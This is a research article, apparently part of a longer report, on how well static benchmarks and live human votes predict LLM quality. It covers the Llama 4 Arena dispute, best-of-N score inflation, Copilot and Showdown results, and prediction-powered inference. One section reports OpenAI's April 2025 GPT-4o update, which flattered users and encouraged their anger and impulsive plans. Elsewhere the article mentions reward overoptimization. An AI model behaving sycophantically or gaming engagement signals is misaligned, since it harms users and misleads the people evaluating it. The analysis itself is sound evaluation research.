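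Meta released a different version of Llama 4 from the one on Arena. Meta had labeled the Arena version as experimental, but many users assumed that its score applied to the model they could download, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Arena published more than 2,000 battles in which the experimental version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with many emojis. The released version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

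Willison quotes a statement from Arena saying Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customized "to optimize for human preference". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets. He said the uneven quality people noticed came from services that were still setting up the model.

Style control would not have revealed the size of the gap between the experimental and released versions. It moved the experimental version from second place to fifth, while the released version ranked 32nd. One likely reason is that style control at the time adjusted for length and formatting but not for emojis or tone. The experimental version may also have had better content. And a gap of 30 places can be a modest difference in score, because many models in the middle of the leaderboard are nearly tied.

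People did prefer the experimental version's answers, but it was a mistake to use their votes as evidence about the released version. Using the experimental version's static benchmark scores that way would have been the same mistake, but running the benchmark on the released version could have exposed the difference before launch.

### Private tests and unequal data

Meta announced one version, but Singh and colleagues identified 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to Llama 4, using combined records of 2 million battles and 243 models. Google had 10 private models between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none. A company could test several versions, publish the best score and withdraw the others. Singh and colleagues argue that only a few favored companies knew they could do this. Arena replies that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any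 company could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself.

They also disagree about how much data open models received. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while fully open-source models received 8.9%. Arena puts the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues put models with public weights but undisclosed training data in a separate group, which received 29.7%. Adding the two groups gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

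The dispute over individual companies is more substantial. Google and OpenAI each had a model that took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. More battles give a company more examples of what voters ask and like, which it can use in training.

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Prompts change over time, so a retired model's score is based on older prompts. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others. A retired model's score on a static benchmark with recent prompts may therefore disagree with its Arena score, even if both are accurate.

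### The best of 27

Testing many versions of a model inflates the best score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests 27 identical models, and each score has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top scorer looks about 10 points better than it is. That is more than the gap between Arena's top two models in November 2026. The error matters even more because very few votes can decide which model ranks first, as Huang and colleagues found.

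Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small image-and-text model to the live site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise, as Arena points out. But a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from that noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

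The size of the advantage is the most disputed number. Singh and colleagues estimate it at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. These estimates imply that the versions' scores have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. Arena objects that such figures reflect the spread Singh and colleagues chose for their simulation, and the difference between the two standard deviations supports this objection.

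Arena estimates that taking the best of 50 tests, each with 3,000 votes, raises a score by about 11 points. A simple calculation gives a similar figure of 11.5 points, since 3,000 votes with 35% ties give a standard error of about 5.1 points and the best of 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard errors too high.

But Arena's estimate covers only luck, and real versions also differ in quality, as Singh and colleagues stress in The Decoder's account of the dispute. Suppose the 27 versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise still has one of 5 points. The best version will then score about 22 points above average. About 18 of those points are real, meaning they would hold up with new voters, and 4 are luck. Arena sees the 18 points as a benefit, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues see an unfair advantage over a company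 that tests only one version, and a risk that the winner merely suits Arena's visitors.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company that wants a leaderboard score before releasing a model must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena removes the model if the two differ. It also publishes a list of retired models and no longer lets companies stop a public model's test once it has begun. Companies can still test several private versions, and Arena still reports those results only to them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time.

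If Arena tested a model before release, it also marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena said it planned to require 2,000 of them. A standard error of 5 points corresponds to about 4,800 votes if there are no ties. If that many pre-release votes still count, the best of 27 identical models would still look about 7 points too good after 2,000 new votes. Ranking models only by votes cast after release would remove this inflation, but the new scores would be noisier at first.

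### How tuning to each kind fails

Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions inflates scores more lastingly on a static benchmark than on a live site. If people like 27 versions equally, the judge's bias toward each version has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the limited number of prompts adds noise of 5, the highest-scoring version will again score about 22 points above average. Testing it on new prompts will remove the 4 points of luck, but the other 18 come from the judge's bias and will remain for as long as the developer uses the same judge. On the live site, the lasting 18 points were a real preference among the site's visitors.

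Tuning to a static benchmark is also much cheaper than tuning to live votes. Measuring 27 versions on Arena with a standard error of 5 points takes about 130,000 votes, whereas running all of them through Arena-Hard at its 2024 price costs less than $700. A developer can therefore afford to test thousands of versions on a static benchmark or to train directly against its judge, though such training risks reward overoptimization. If the benchmark score keeps rising while the live score stays level, the developer is probably tuning to the judge. If the live score drops after release, the cause is more likely to be luck in the earlier votes or, as with Llama 4, the release of a different model from the one tested.

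## Do the scores carry over to other users and to deployed products?

The scores carry over only in part. The same models can rank quite differently when people use them for other tasks, and a higher benchmark score is weak evidence that an update will improve a product. Users of a product also react to things besides the content of the model's answers, such as how quickly the answers arrive and how often they interrupt the user. Even a live test that measures people's preferences correctly can favor a model that is bad for them.

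### From the chat window to the code editor

Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, tested whether models rank differently when people accept code suggestions while typing than when they ask a chatbot for code. They built a free extension for the code editor VS Code that shows two possible continuations of the user's code, each from a different model. The user presses Tab to insert the top one or Shift+Tab to insert the bottom one, and the extension records the choice as a vote. Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

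| Ranking compared with Copilot Arena's | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, coding prompts | 0.62 |
| Chatbot Arena, all prompts | 0.48 |
| Three static coding benchmarks | 0.10, −0.10 and −0.15 |

The static benchmarks were LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, which each covered at least eight of the ten models.

Noise in the votes can't explain correlations this low. The ten models fell into three tiers of three, five and two models, with similar scores within each tier. A ranking that put every model in the right tier but ordered each tier at random would still have a correlation of about 0.85 on average, so the static benchmarks must have put several models in the wrong tier.

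But ten models are a small sample. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.62 runs from about 0 to 0.90, and the interval for a correlation of 0.10 over eight models runs from −0.65 to 0.75. With another set of models, the static benchmarks might do as well as Chatbot Arena.

These three benchmarks measure correctness, not preference, so the result also isn't direct evidence against static preference benchmarks. A programmer may accept a slightly wrong suggestion because it saves typing. A fair test of a static preference benchmark would have a reward model or LLM judge choose between the same pairs of completions that the programmers saw.

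The tasks differ as well as the measure:

| | Copilot Arena | Chatbot Arena, coding prompts | The three static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming languages | 103 | at least 17 | 1 each |
| Median length of the input, in characters | 1,600 | 1,400 | 1,100 to 2,300 |
| Length that 95% of inputs stay below | 18,000 | 7,800 | 1,900 to 3,900 |
| Tasks that fill a gap in existing code | most | 2.6% | none |

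Chi and colleagues divided the votes in four ways to find out which differences matter, and for each split they counted the model pairs whose win rate changed by more than 16.6 percentage points. Of the 45 pairs, 14 changed that much between algorithm work and work on websites or their servers, 8 between long and short inputs, 7 between filling gaps in code and continuing it, and 3 between Python and other programming languages.

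Some of these changes are noise. The long-input and short-input groups each contain a fifth of the votes, about 52 per pair of models, and with so few votes chance alone would push about four pairs past the cutoff. The 14 changes between types of task are harder to explain by chance. They may explain why a benchmark of competition problems would rank models differently, since algorithm design made up only 18% of the programmers' work.

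The votes also leave out most of the programmers' experience. The extension showed over 4.5 million suggestions in pairs, and programmers accepted a suggestion from at most one pair in about 190. The votes show which suggestion was better in those pairs, but not how often a model's suggestions were unwanted interruptions.

A model's usefulness also depended on how the extension prompted it. Chat models write from left to right, and many were bad at filling gaps in code. Chi and colleagues therefore told the models to repeat some of the code on either side of the gap, and the extension then deleted the repeated code. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on a gap-filling test from 56.1% to 73.0%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7.4% to 49%. A benchmark that used the plain prompt would have underrated both models for this product.

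### Voting in the middle of a conversation

SEAL Showdown collects votes during ordinary chats, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). People pick a model to talk to, and the app occasionally offers a comparison, which they can decline before seeing any answers. If they accept, they see one answer from the model they were using and one from another model, with both models' names hidden. The conversation then continues from the answer they preferred.

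The prompts are mostly everyday questions and small talk. Coding makes up 12.4% of them and reasoning problems 4.0%, and most of the prompts require no more than a high school or college education to answer. This mix affects which models do well. Several Claude models come in two versions, one that answers immediately and one that uses an extended "thinking" step first. The thinking versions did better on hard prompts, but there were too few hard prompts to raise their ranking. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1094 without thinking and 1067 with it. An adjustment for loading time contributed to this gap, and without any style adjustments the two versions tied for second place.

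Suppose the thinking version of a model wins 60% of votes against the plain version on hard prompts and 48% on the rest. If 10% of prompts are hard, it wins 49.2% of all votes and ranks below the plain version. If 40% are hard, it wins 52.8% and ranks above it. Each ranking is correct for the users whose votes produced it. A developer who knows how each version does on hard and easy prompts can recalculate the ranking for a different mix, but the overall score alone isn't enough to do this.

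In a later edition of the leaderboard from Scale AI, the chat version of GPT-5.2 ties for first place, while the reasoning version ranks eleventh. The chat version of GPT-5 ranks eighth and the reasoning version twenty-fourth. Reasoning versions don't always rank lower, though. Claude Opus 4.5 ranks second with thinking and third without it.

The ranking also depends on who votes. A few heavy users can't dominate Showdown's results, because people who made fewer than 20 comparisons cast 95% of the votes. But nearly nine in ten users had been to college, their median age was 31, and a quarter lived in North America. About 65% wrote in English. A company whose customers are mostly retired, or mostly write in Turkish, would need to check whether the ranking holds for votes from similar people.

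Showdown and Arena seem to rank some models similarly and others differently. In the 2025 Arena votes that Neuhof and Benjamini analyzed, Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first and o3 second. On Showdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro was also first before style adjustments, but ten of the 12 other entries scored higher than o3. The comparison is rough because the two leaderboards included different models and covered different periods. Formatting explains part of the gap. On Showdown, o3 often answered in plain text without headings or lists, and adjusting only for formatting moved it from ninth place to fifth.

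Speed can have opposite effects in different products. The longer people waited on Copilot Arena, the less likely they were to accept either suggestion. On Showdown, voters tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that voters associate waiting with careful thought, though the slower answers may have been better in ways the analysis didn't measure. A benchmark that scores only the text of an answer would miss both effects.

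### Twenty experiments on GitHub Copilot

Companies that sell AI products often want to know whether an update will change what users do. They find out with A/B tests, which randomly give some users the new version and others the current one. Microsoft compared A/B test results with offline benchmarks for GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft CodeAI and VS Code teams, 2026) describes how the teams merged three models into one, in two stages, and tested 24 candidates on users.

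They stopped four of the tests early, mostly because the candidate was clearly worse. For the other 20, they calculated how well five offline benchmarks predicted each candidate's effect on users. The two stages had different starting points, so each has its own Spearman correlations, based on eight to ten experiments. "Code kept" is the number of characters that users accepted and had not removed five minutes later.

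| Offline benchmark | Effect on users | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation Tests: match with suggestions that people had labeled good or bad | Suggestions accepted | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Simulation Tests | Suggestions dismissed | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Augmented HumanEval: share of filled-in code that passes tests | Code kept | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Output View Kind: number of times the model suggests nothing | Code kept | 0.28 | −0.19 |
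| Pseudo-Online Evaluation: ratio of acceptances to rejections by an LLM judge | Suggestions dismissed | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Pseudo-Online Evaluation | Code kept | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Qualitative Must-Haves: 19 cases based on past failures | Code kept | too few data | 0.06 |

The teams examined 18 pairings of a benchmark score with an effect on users and found no statistically significant associations after correcting for the number of tests.

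The Pseudo-Online Evaluation is the closest of the five to a static preference benchmark. It replays moments when Copilot made a suggestion and the user's response was recorded, and an LLM judge assesses what the new model would have suggested. Candidates that scored better tended to have fewer dismissals in both stages, but didn't consistently add more code that users kept.

Users dismissed more suggestions from candidates that scored higher on the Simulation Tests. These candidates probably made more suggestions, which gave users more to accept and more to dismiss. A developer who chose the highest-scoring candidate could therefore have made the product more annoying.

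Ten experiments can rule out very little. A correlation near zero would have a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.6, so the benchmark could still be a useful predictor of the outcome, though not an almost perfect one. With a correction for multiple tests across about 32 correlations, a single correlation would need to reach roughly 0.86 to be significant on its own. A benchmark with a true correlation of 0.7 would reach that threshold only about one time in seven.

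The experiments' results were also noisy. In the two tests of the final model, the effect on dismissals had a standard error of 5 to 6 percentage points. If the candidates' true effects varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, even a perfect benchmark would correlate at only about 0.7 with the measured effects.

Screening probably lowered the correlations further by narrowing the range of models tested on users (range restriction). For later candidates, the teams used the 19 cases to pick promising versions, ran the other four benchmarks on those, and had colleagues try the best ones before any A/B test. The weak models never reached users, so the study can't show how well the benchmarks identify them. The 19-case benchmark may be good at filtering out broken models even though it can't predict which of the remaining models users will like.

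Changes to the editor had large effects that no benchmark of the model alone could predict. The teams tested the final model twice against the same pair of older models, first by itself and then with four changes to how the editor handled its suggestions.

| Change compared with the older models | New model alone | New model and editor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | +2.9% (±7.5) | +4.4% (±7.4) |
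| Suggestions dismissed | +12.2% (±12.2) | −10.1% (±9.9) |
| Code kept after 30 seconds | −13.3% (±7.5) | −3.3% (±5.7) |
| Code kept after 5 minutes | −11.6% (±7.8) | −2.4% (±6.0) |

The two effects on dismissals are barely significant, and the second is not significant after correcting for the 12 outcomes in the test. But a separate comparison supports the same conclusion. With the model unchanged, stopping the editor from bringing back suggestions that users had ignored cut dismissals by 22.4%.

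### Predicting whether people come back

A company can also build an offline score specifically to predict its A/B tests. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, did this at Meta for a chat assistant:

1. Train a classifier on logged conversations to predict whether a user will start another session within six hours.
2. Have the current and the candidate version answer the same 4,832 stored conversations, and compare their average scores from the classifier.
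3. Convert the difference into a predicted change in engagement, using a formula fitted to past A/B tests. Besides the classifier's score, the formula uses three facts about the candidate, including whether it belongs to a stronger or weaker tier of models than the current version.

This resembles the procedure that Schultzberg recommends. Li, Nath and colleagues then froze the formula and applied it to eight later experiments with 113 comparisons between a candidate and a current version. The formula makes a prediction only if its error margin excludes zero. They counted a prediction as correct if the A/B test found a significant change in the same direction over seven days, and summarized the results as

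F1 = 2 × correct predictions / (predictions made + significant changes)

which is 100% if the formula predicts every significant change and nothing else.

| Comparisons | Method | Predictions | Correct | Wrong direction | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 113 | Classifier alone | 72 | 24 | 31 | 34.3% |
| All 113 | Full formula | 75 | 58 | 0 | 81.1% |
| 35 between tiers | Classifier alone | 32 | 1 | 31 | 3.0% |
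| 35 between tiers | Full formula | 33 | 33 | 0 | 97.1% |
| 78 within a tier | Classifier alone | 40 | 23 | 0 | 63.0% |
| 78 within a tier | Full formula | 42 | 25 | 0 | 66.7% |

The overall figure of 81.1% overstates how well the formula works for most decisions. Nearly all its advantage over the classifier comes from comparisons between tiers, where the classifier was almost always wrong and the tier label corrected it. But a developer already knows which tier a candidate belongs to without scoring any answers. Meta uses the formula mainly to choose between versions from one training run or between sets of instructions, and these comparisons are mostly within a tier. Within a tier, the full formula got only two more predictions right than the classifier, which could easily be luck.

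Even so, the results within a tier are better than chance. The A/B tests found significant changes in 33 of those 78 comparisons. The formula made 42 predictions and got 25 right, while 42 random predictions would have been right about 9 times. The formula's other 17 predictions were false alarms or changes too small for the A/B test to confirm. It also missed 8 of the 33 significant changes.

Many of the 113 comparisons are not independent, because 100 of them come from four experiments whose versions share control groups and users. Leaving out one experiment at a time gives within-tier F1 scores between 48% and 83%. All the predictions existed before the experiments began, but Li, Nath and colleagues chose the analysis, including the division by tier, afterwards.

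They also compared the formula with five other evaluators the company used, a mix of LLM judges and rule-based checks. On 157 comparisons from seven experiments, the formula's F1 was 72.4%, compared with 46.7% for the best of the five. The comparison somewhat favors the formula, since the judges had no record of past A/B tests to learn from. But it suggests that a general judge of answer quality is a poor guide to whether people will use a product more.

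The choice of prompts mattered here, as it did for Arena-Hard. An LLM judge picked the points in conversations where a good and a bad assistant would differ most. The F1 was 66% with 100 of these points and 32% with 100 random ones, but the advantage disappeared as the set grew to the full pool of 5,000. Simulating three more turns of each conversation also seemed to help, but the gain was too uncertain to confirm in a broader set of experiments.

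Predicting engagement is different from predicting whether people benefit. A user may return within six hours because the assistant was helpful, or because its first answer didn't work. The classifier gives both visits the same label. Li, Nath and colleagues warn that tuning an assistant to this score could reward needlessly long interactions, and say the score should never be used to decide a launch.

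### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, but it also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company's checks had found before the release:

- **Offline evaluations** generally looked good, including those that tested the model's behavior. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty.
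- **A/B tests** suggested that the small group of users who tried the update liked it. These tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people use the model.
- **Expert testers** were less happy. Some said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone, but the hands-on testing did not specifically identify sycophancy.

OpenAI had to decide whether some testers' vague feeling that the model was odd outweighed its good numbers. The newsletter Interconnects describes how hard it is for testers to say what is wrong with such a model, and how risky it feels to rely on their judgments. OpenAI relied on the numbers and finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

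OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The explanation is plausible but unproven, since OpenAI has published no experiment that separates the changes' effects. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also quotes an OpenAI model designer who blamed the instructions the model launched with.

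In this failure, unlike the others in this section, the offline and live results agreed. A study of how well OpenAI's benchmarks predicted its A/B tests would have counted the update as a success. But OpenAI wanted a model that would serve people well after the conversation ended, and both results were misleading about that.

The bias-and-noise model can't represent this problem, because it defines quality as what live voters prefer. To include it, split that preference into two parts:

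preference = later benefit + immediate appeal

Immediate appeal here means whatever wins votes without helping the user later, such as agreeing with a bad plan. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, and each version's Arena score is the sum of its immediate appeal and its later benefit, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 10 points each. With unlimited votes, the most popular version will score about 28 points above average. On average, 14 of those points will come from later benefit and 14 from immediate appeal. More votes can't separate the two, because voters choose before they know how the advice turns out.

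The two differ little for some tasks. A person who asks for a joke, for example, knows at once whether it is funny. They differ more for personal advice and for factual answers that users can't check. OpenAI admits it had not realized so many people were seeking personal advice from ChatGPT.

Companies can get closer to measuring later benefit by tracking what happens after users make a choice. In the Copilot experiments, the new model alone had about as many accepted suggestions as the older ones, but users had 12% less code from it after five minutes, a difference that a count of acceptances would have missed. Later deletion was probably not the main reason, because the difference was just as large after 30 seconds. The accepted suggestions may have been shorter.

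Such measures also have flaws. Code that survives for five minutes can still contain a bug, and people may keep returning to an assistant that flatters them. Some faults are easier to find through careful testing than through these measures. While developing the Copilot model, the Microsoft teams found by using it themselves that it sometimes put the right code a line or more away from where it belonged, which neither their benchmarks nor their A/B tests had shown.

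Once someone has noticed a fault, developers can use a fixed test to check every later version for it. The Microsoft teams built their 19-case benchmark for this purpose. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over problems with a model's behavior even if the A/B tests looked good.

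## How can a few live votes check and correct a static score?

A developer can ask people to vote on a random sample of prompts, measure how far the proxy is off on that sample, and correct its score on all the other prompts. This removes the proxy's bias, however large, but saves only a modest number of votes. If the proxy predicts between two-thirds and three-quarters of votes correctly, combining it with 1,000 human votes gives an estimate about as precise as 1,100 to 1,300 human votes would give alone.

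### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, adapted the correction from survey statistics. Their estimate is

corrected average = proxy's average on unvoted prompts + average of (human vote − proxy vote) on voted prompts

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new version of a model to the old one. An LLM judge picks the new version on 58% of 20,000 prompts that nobody has voted on. People and the judge both compare the two versions on another 1,000 prompts, where the judge picks the new version 570 times and people pick it 526 times. The judge overrates the new version by 4.4 percentage points on these prompts, and subtracting that from 58% gives a corrected win rate of 53.6%.

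The estimate is unbiased because the judge's bias cancels out, whatever its size. The bias raises the judge's average on the unvoted prompts and lowers the average difference on the voted prompts by the same amount.

This works only if the judge did not learn from the votes used to check it. A reward model trained on those 1,000 votes would match them better than it would match new votes, so the developer would underestimate its bias.

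The prompts that get live votes must also resemble the rest. Suppose the judge overrates the new version by 10 percentage points on easy prompts and judges hard ones fairly. If 80% of all prompts are easy, its overall bias is 8 percentage points. But if only 20% of the prompts with votes are easy, the developer will measure a bias of 2 percentage points and leave the other 6 uncorrected, an error of about 40 Arena points. A developer who knows the true mix can fix this by weighting each vote on an easy prompt by 4 and each vote on a hard prompt by 1/4.

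A judge that is often wrong can add more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge's votes a weight, λ:

corrected average = human average on voted prompts + λ × (proxy's average on unvoted prompts − proxy's average on voted prompts)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 leaves only the human result. In the example, the judge picked the new version on 57% of the voted prompts and 58% of the others, which suggests that the voted sample was slightly unfavorable to the new version. The formula raises the human result by λ times that one-point difference. The best λ here is about 0.48.

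| Estimate | New version's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 58.0% | 57.3% to 58.7% |
| Human votes alone | 52.6% | 49.5% to 55.7% |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | 53.6% | 50.4% to 56.8% |
| Corrected, λ = 0.48 | 53.1% | 50.3% to 55.8% |

The judge alone gives by far the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't account for the judge's bias. With the best λ, the corrected estimate is more precise than human votes alone, and here it is just precise enough to show that the new version is better.

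The same correction works for Arena scores. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the error that the Bradley–Terry fit minimizes. The method takes the error on the human votes, adds λ times the error on the judge's votes for pairs without human votes, and subtracts λ times the error on the judge's votes for pairs with them. Arena's AutoEval is a different method. It scores a new model before anyone has voted on it, so it can't correct for the reward model's bias toward that model.

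### How many votes the correction saves

The usual measure of the saving is the effective sample size, which is the number of human votes that would give an equally narrow interval without the proxy. It depends on the correlation ρ between human and proxy votes on the same prompts. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that when proxy votes are plentiful and λ is well chosen,

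votes needed with the proxy ≈ (1 − ρ²) × votes needed without it

If people and the proxy each choose either side half the time, the correlation ρ between their choices is twice the proxy's accuracy minus 1. A proxy that predicts 74% of votes correctly has a correlation of 0.48, so the developer needs 1 − 0.48², or 77%, of the usual number of votes.

| Votes the proxy predicts correctly | Correlation with human votes | 1,000 human votes do the work of |
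|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 1,040 |
| 66% | 0.32 | 1,110 |
| 74% | 0.48 | 1,300 |
| 83% | 0.66 | 1,770 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 2,780 |

Without the right λ, the proxy that agrees with voters on 74% of prompts would not reduce the number of human votes needed. It disagrees on the other 26%, so the differences between human and proxy votes have a variance of 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 variance of the human votes.

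Even a very good proxy saves few live votes because people disagree with each other. If an expert agreed with the crowd on 83% of comparisons, the highest rate in the early Chatbot Arena data, combining the expert's judgments with 1,000 votes would give an estimate only about as precise as 1,770 votes alone.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) argue in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for the newest models, adding an LLM judge helps no more than doubling the human data would. In their experiments, the savings in human data were smaller than this limit allows.

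Boyeau and colleagues tested the method on about 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 20 models. They repeatedly hid most of the votes, used GPT-4o mini as the judge, and compared the results with the scores from all the votes. The effective sample size was 20% to 25% larger than with human votes alone, as the formula predicts for a judge that gets 70% to 72% of balanced votes right. With other judges, the gain was 20% to 35%.

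Ties reduce the number of votes a judge saves. Suppose 35% of votes are ties, each tie counts as half a win, and the judge always picks a side. If the judge is right on 74% of decisive votes, adding its verdicts to 1,000 live votes gives only about the same precision as 1,180 live votes alone.

A developer can get more from the same votes by using the proxy's probabilities rather than just its picks, which Boyeau and colleagues' version of the method allows. Suppose a reward model's confidence in its preferred answer is spread evenly between 50% and 98% and is well calibrated. Its picks are still right 74% of the time, but 1,000 decisive votes now give an estimate as precise as about 1,440 votes would without the proxy, because its confident predictions count for more than its uncertain ones.

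*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes two further refinements. One sets λ separately for each group of prompts, which helps if the judge is more accurate on mathematics than on fiction. The other collects more human votes where the judge is least certain, then adjusts for the uneven sampling.

Separate weights are a problem for groups with few votes, because the developer has to estimate λ from those same votes. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed data and plentiful proxy labels, the correction beats n human labels alone only if the correlation between proxy and human labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2). A correlation of 0.48 is high enough with 7 votes, but a correlation of 0.1 requires more than 102.

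### When to leave the proxy uncorrected

Using the judge's votes without a correction saves far more human votes, because the developer needs none on the new model. But the larger the judge's bias, the less accurate the result. In a head-to-head test without ties, a judge with a bias of 5 Arena points is about as accurate as 4,800 human votes. A bias of 10 points reduces that to about 1,200 votes, and a bias of 50 points reduces it to about 50.

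*Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) used language models to label texts for social science, for example by how politely people hedged their requests. Estimates based on the models' labels alone were badly biased. Combining those labels with human labels increased the effective sample size by more than 50% in the best cases.

A developer with a record of the judge's past errors can combine the judge's uncorrected score with the corrected estimate. Suppose the judge's bias has typically been about 10 points, and a corrected estimate from 1,000 votes has a standard error of 9.7 points. Weighting the two about equally reduces the typical error to 7 points, the same as with 2,500 human votes. However, unlike the corrected estimate, the combined score is not protected against an unusually large judge error on a new model.

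### Reweighting the questions

Developers can also use human preferences to reweight the benchmark's questions. If some questions are better than others at predicting what people like, a developer can give them more weight, then use the same weights to score new models that nobody has voted on.

Gutierrez and colleagues did this with BenchAlign, the reweighting method that improved the match between ordinary exams and a ranking by helpfulness. They used results from 4,364 models on 21,065 exam questions. BenchAlign gives each question a weight, and a model's score is the sum of the weights of the questions it got right. It learns the weights with the formula used to train the reward model, but compares pairs of models instead of pairs of answers. Gutierrez and colleagues trained the weights on smaller models and tested them on larger ones. The table shows Spearman's correlations with the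 target rankings for the 142 models with at least 70 billion parameters.

| Target ranking | All questions equal | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, according to the reward model ArmoRM | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness, according to a reward model based on GPT-2 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Honesty, according to ArmoRM | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Coherence, according to ArmoRM | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Verbosity, according to ArmoRM | 0.10 | −0.04 |

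Reward models rather than people produced every target ranking, by scoring the models' answers to 541 other prompts. The two helpfulness results differ widely, even though both reward models are supposed to measure the same thing. At least one of them must therefore be a poor guide to what people find helpful, and a benchmark fitted to it would reproduce its errors.

Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that reweighting works only if the benchmark already correlates positively with the target. But in their results, the size of that correlation poorly predicts whether reweighting will work. Reweighting worked well for coherence but failed for verbosity, which had started with a higher correlation. A developer can find out whether the weights work only by testing them on models that were not used to train them.

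The method also needs a lot of data. It took around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to get good results, and Arena's text leaderboard has only 427 models. A well-chosen set of about 20 models worked almost as well, but Gutierrez and colleagues found such sets only by testing many and comparing the results. They could not use the models' families or generations to choose one in advance.

The weights can be hard to interpret too. In a test where the target was a physics exam, one of the most heavily weighted questions asked for a rap without the words "yo", "check" and "peace", while several geometry problems had weights of almost zero. The weights reflect which questions separated strong from weak models in the training data, and that pattern may not hold for models trained differently.

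### A test with real users

In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) used people's ratings to reweight a benchmark. They ran 15,964 benchmark items on 18 models that hold spoken conversations. They also took seven of these models and had 776 people each talk to one for ten minutes and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 6.

The plain benchmark score had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with average satisfaction, but with only seven models, the 95% interval ran from 0.27 to 0.98. A text model with separate speech software ranked fifth on the benchmark but third with users.

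Gan and colleagues then selected 100 varied items and fitted weights to predict satisfaction, which raised the correlation to 0.98. This figure is too optimistic because they fitted the weights to six models at a time but calculated the correlation over all seven, so six of the seven predictions were for models whose ratings they had already used to fit the weights.

They also ran a fairer test by fitting the weights to five models and predicting which of the other two models people preferred. Seven models give 21 possible pairs to hold out.

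| Benchmark items | Pairs in the right order, equal weights | Pairs in the right order, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 selected items | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| 100 random items | 83.0% | 75.7% |
| All items | 81.0% | 85.7% |

For the selected items, the gain from reweighting is about one pair out of 21, which could easily be luck. The drop for random items shows the danger of fitting 100 weights to five ratings. Many sets of weights will match the five models' ratings, and most of them will reflect noise.

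Reweighting also can't measure something that no item tests. Robotic speech was the most common complaint, appearing in 43% of the 621 cases of dissatisfaction. Gan and colleagues point out that benchmarks rarely cover such qualities systematically, so the weights can capture natural speech only if models that sound natural also do better on the tasks that benchmarks do test.

A company with ratings for only a few models will probably gain more by collecting votes on its next model and correcting that model's score directly.

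### Checking a proxy before relying on it

Suppose a travel company wants an LLM judge to help decide which updates to its chat assistant to release. Switching versions takes work, so the company will release an update only if it leads the current version by at least 20 Arena points, a win rate of 52.9%. Setting this threshold first lets the company work out how accurate the judge has to be. An error of 5 points would rarely change the decision, but an error of 50 points often would.

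The company has live votes on 20 past updates. It uses the oldest eight to choose the judge and write its instructions, then freezes both and tests them on the newest 12. It splits the updates by date because the judge will always have to assess models newer than the ones used to choose it.

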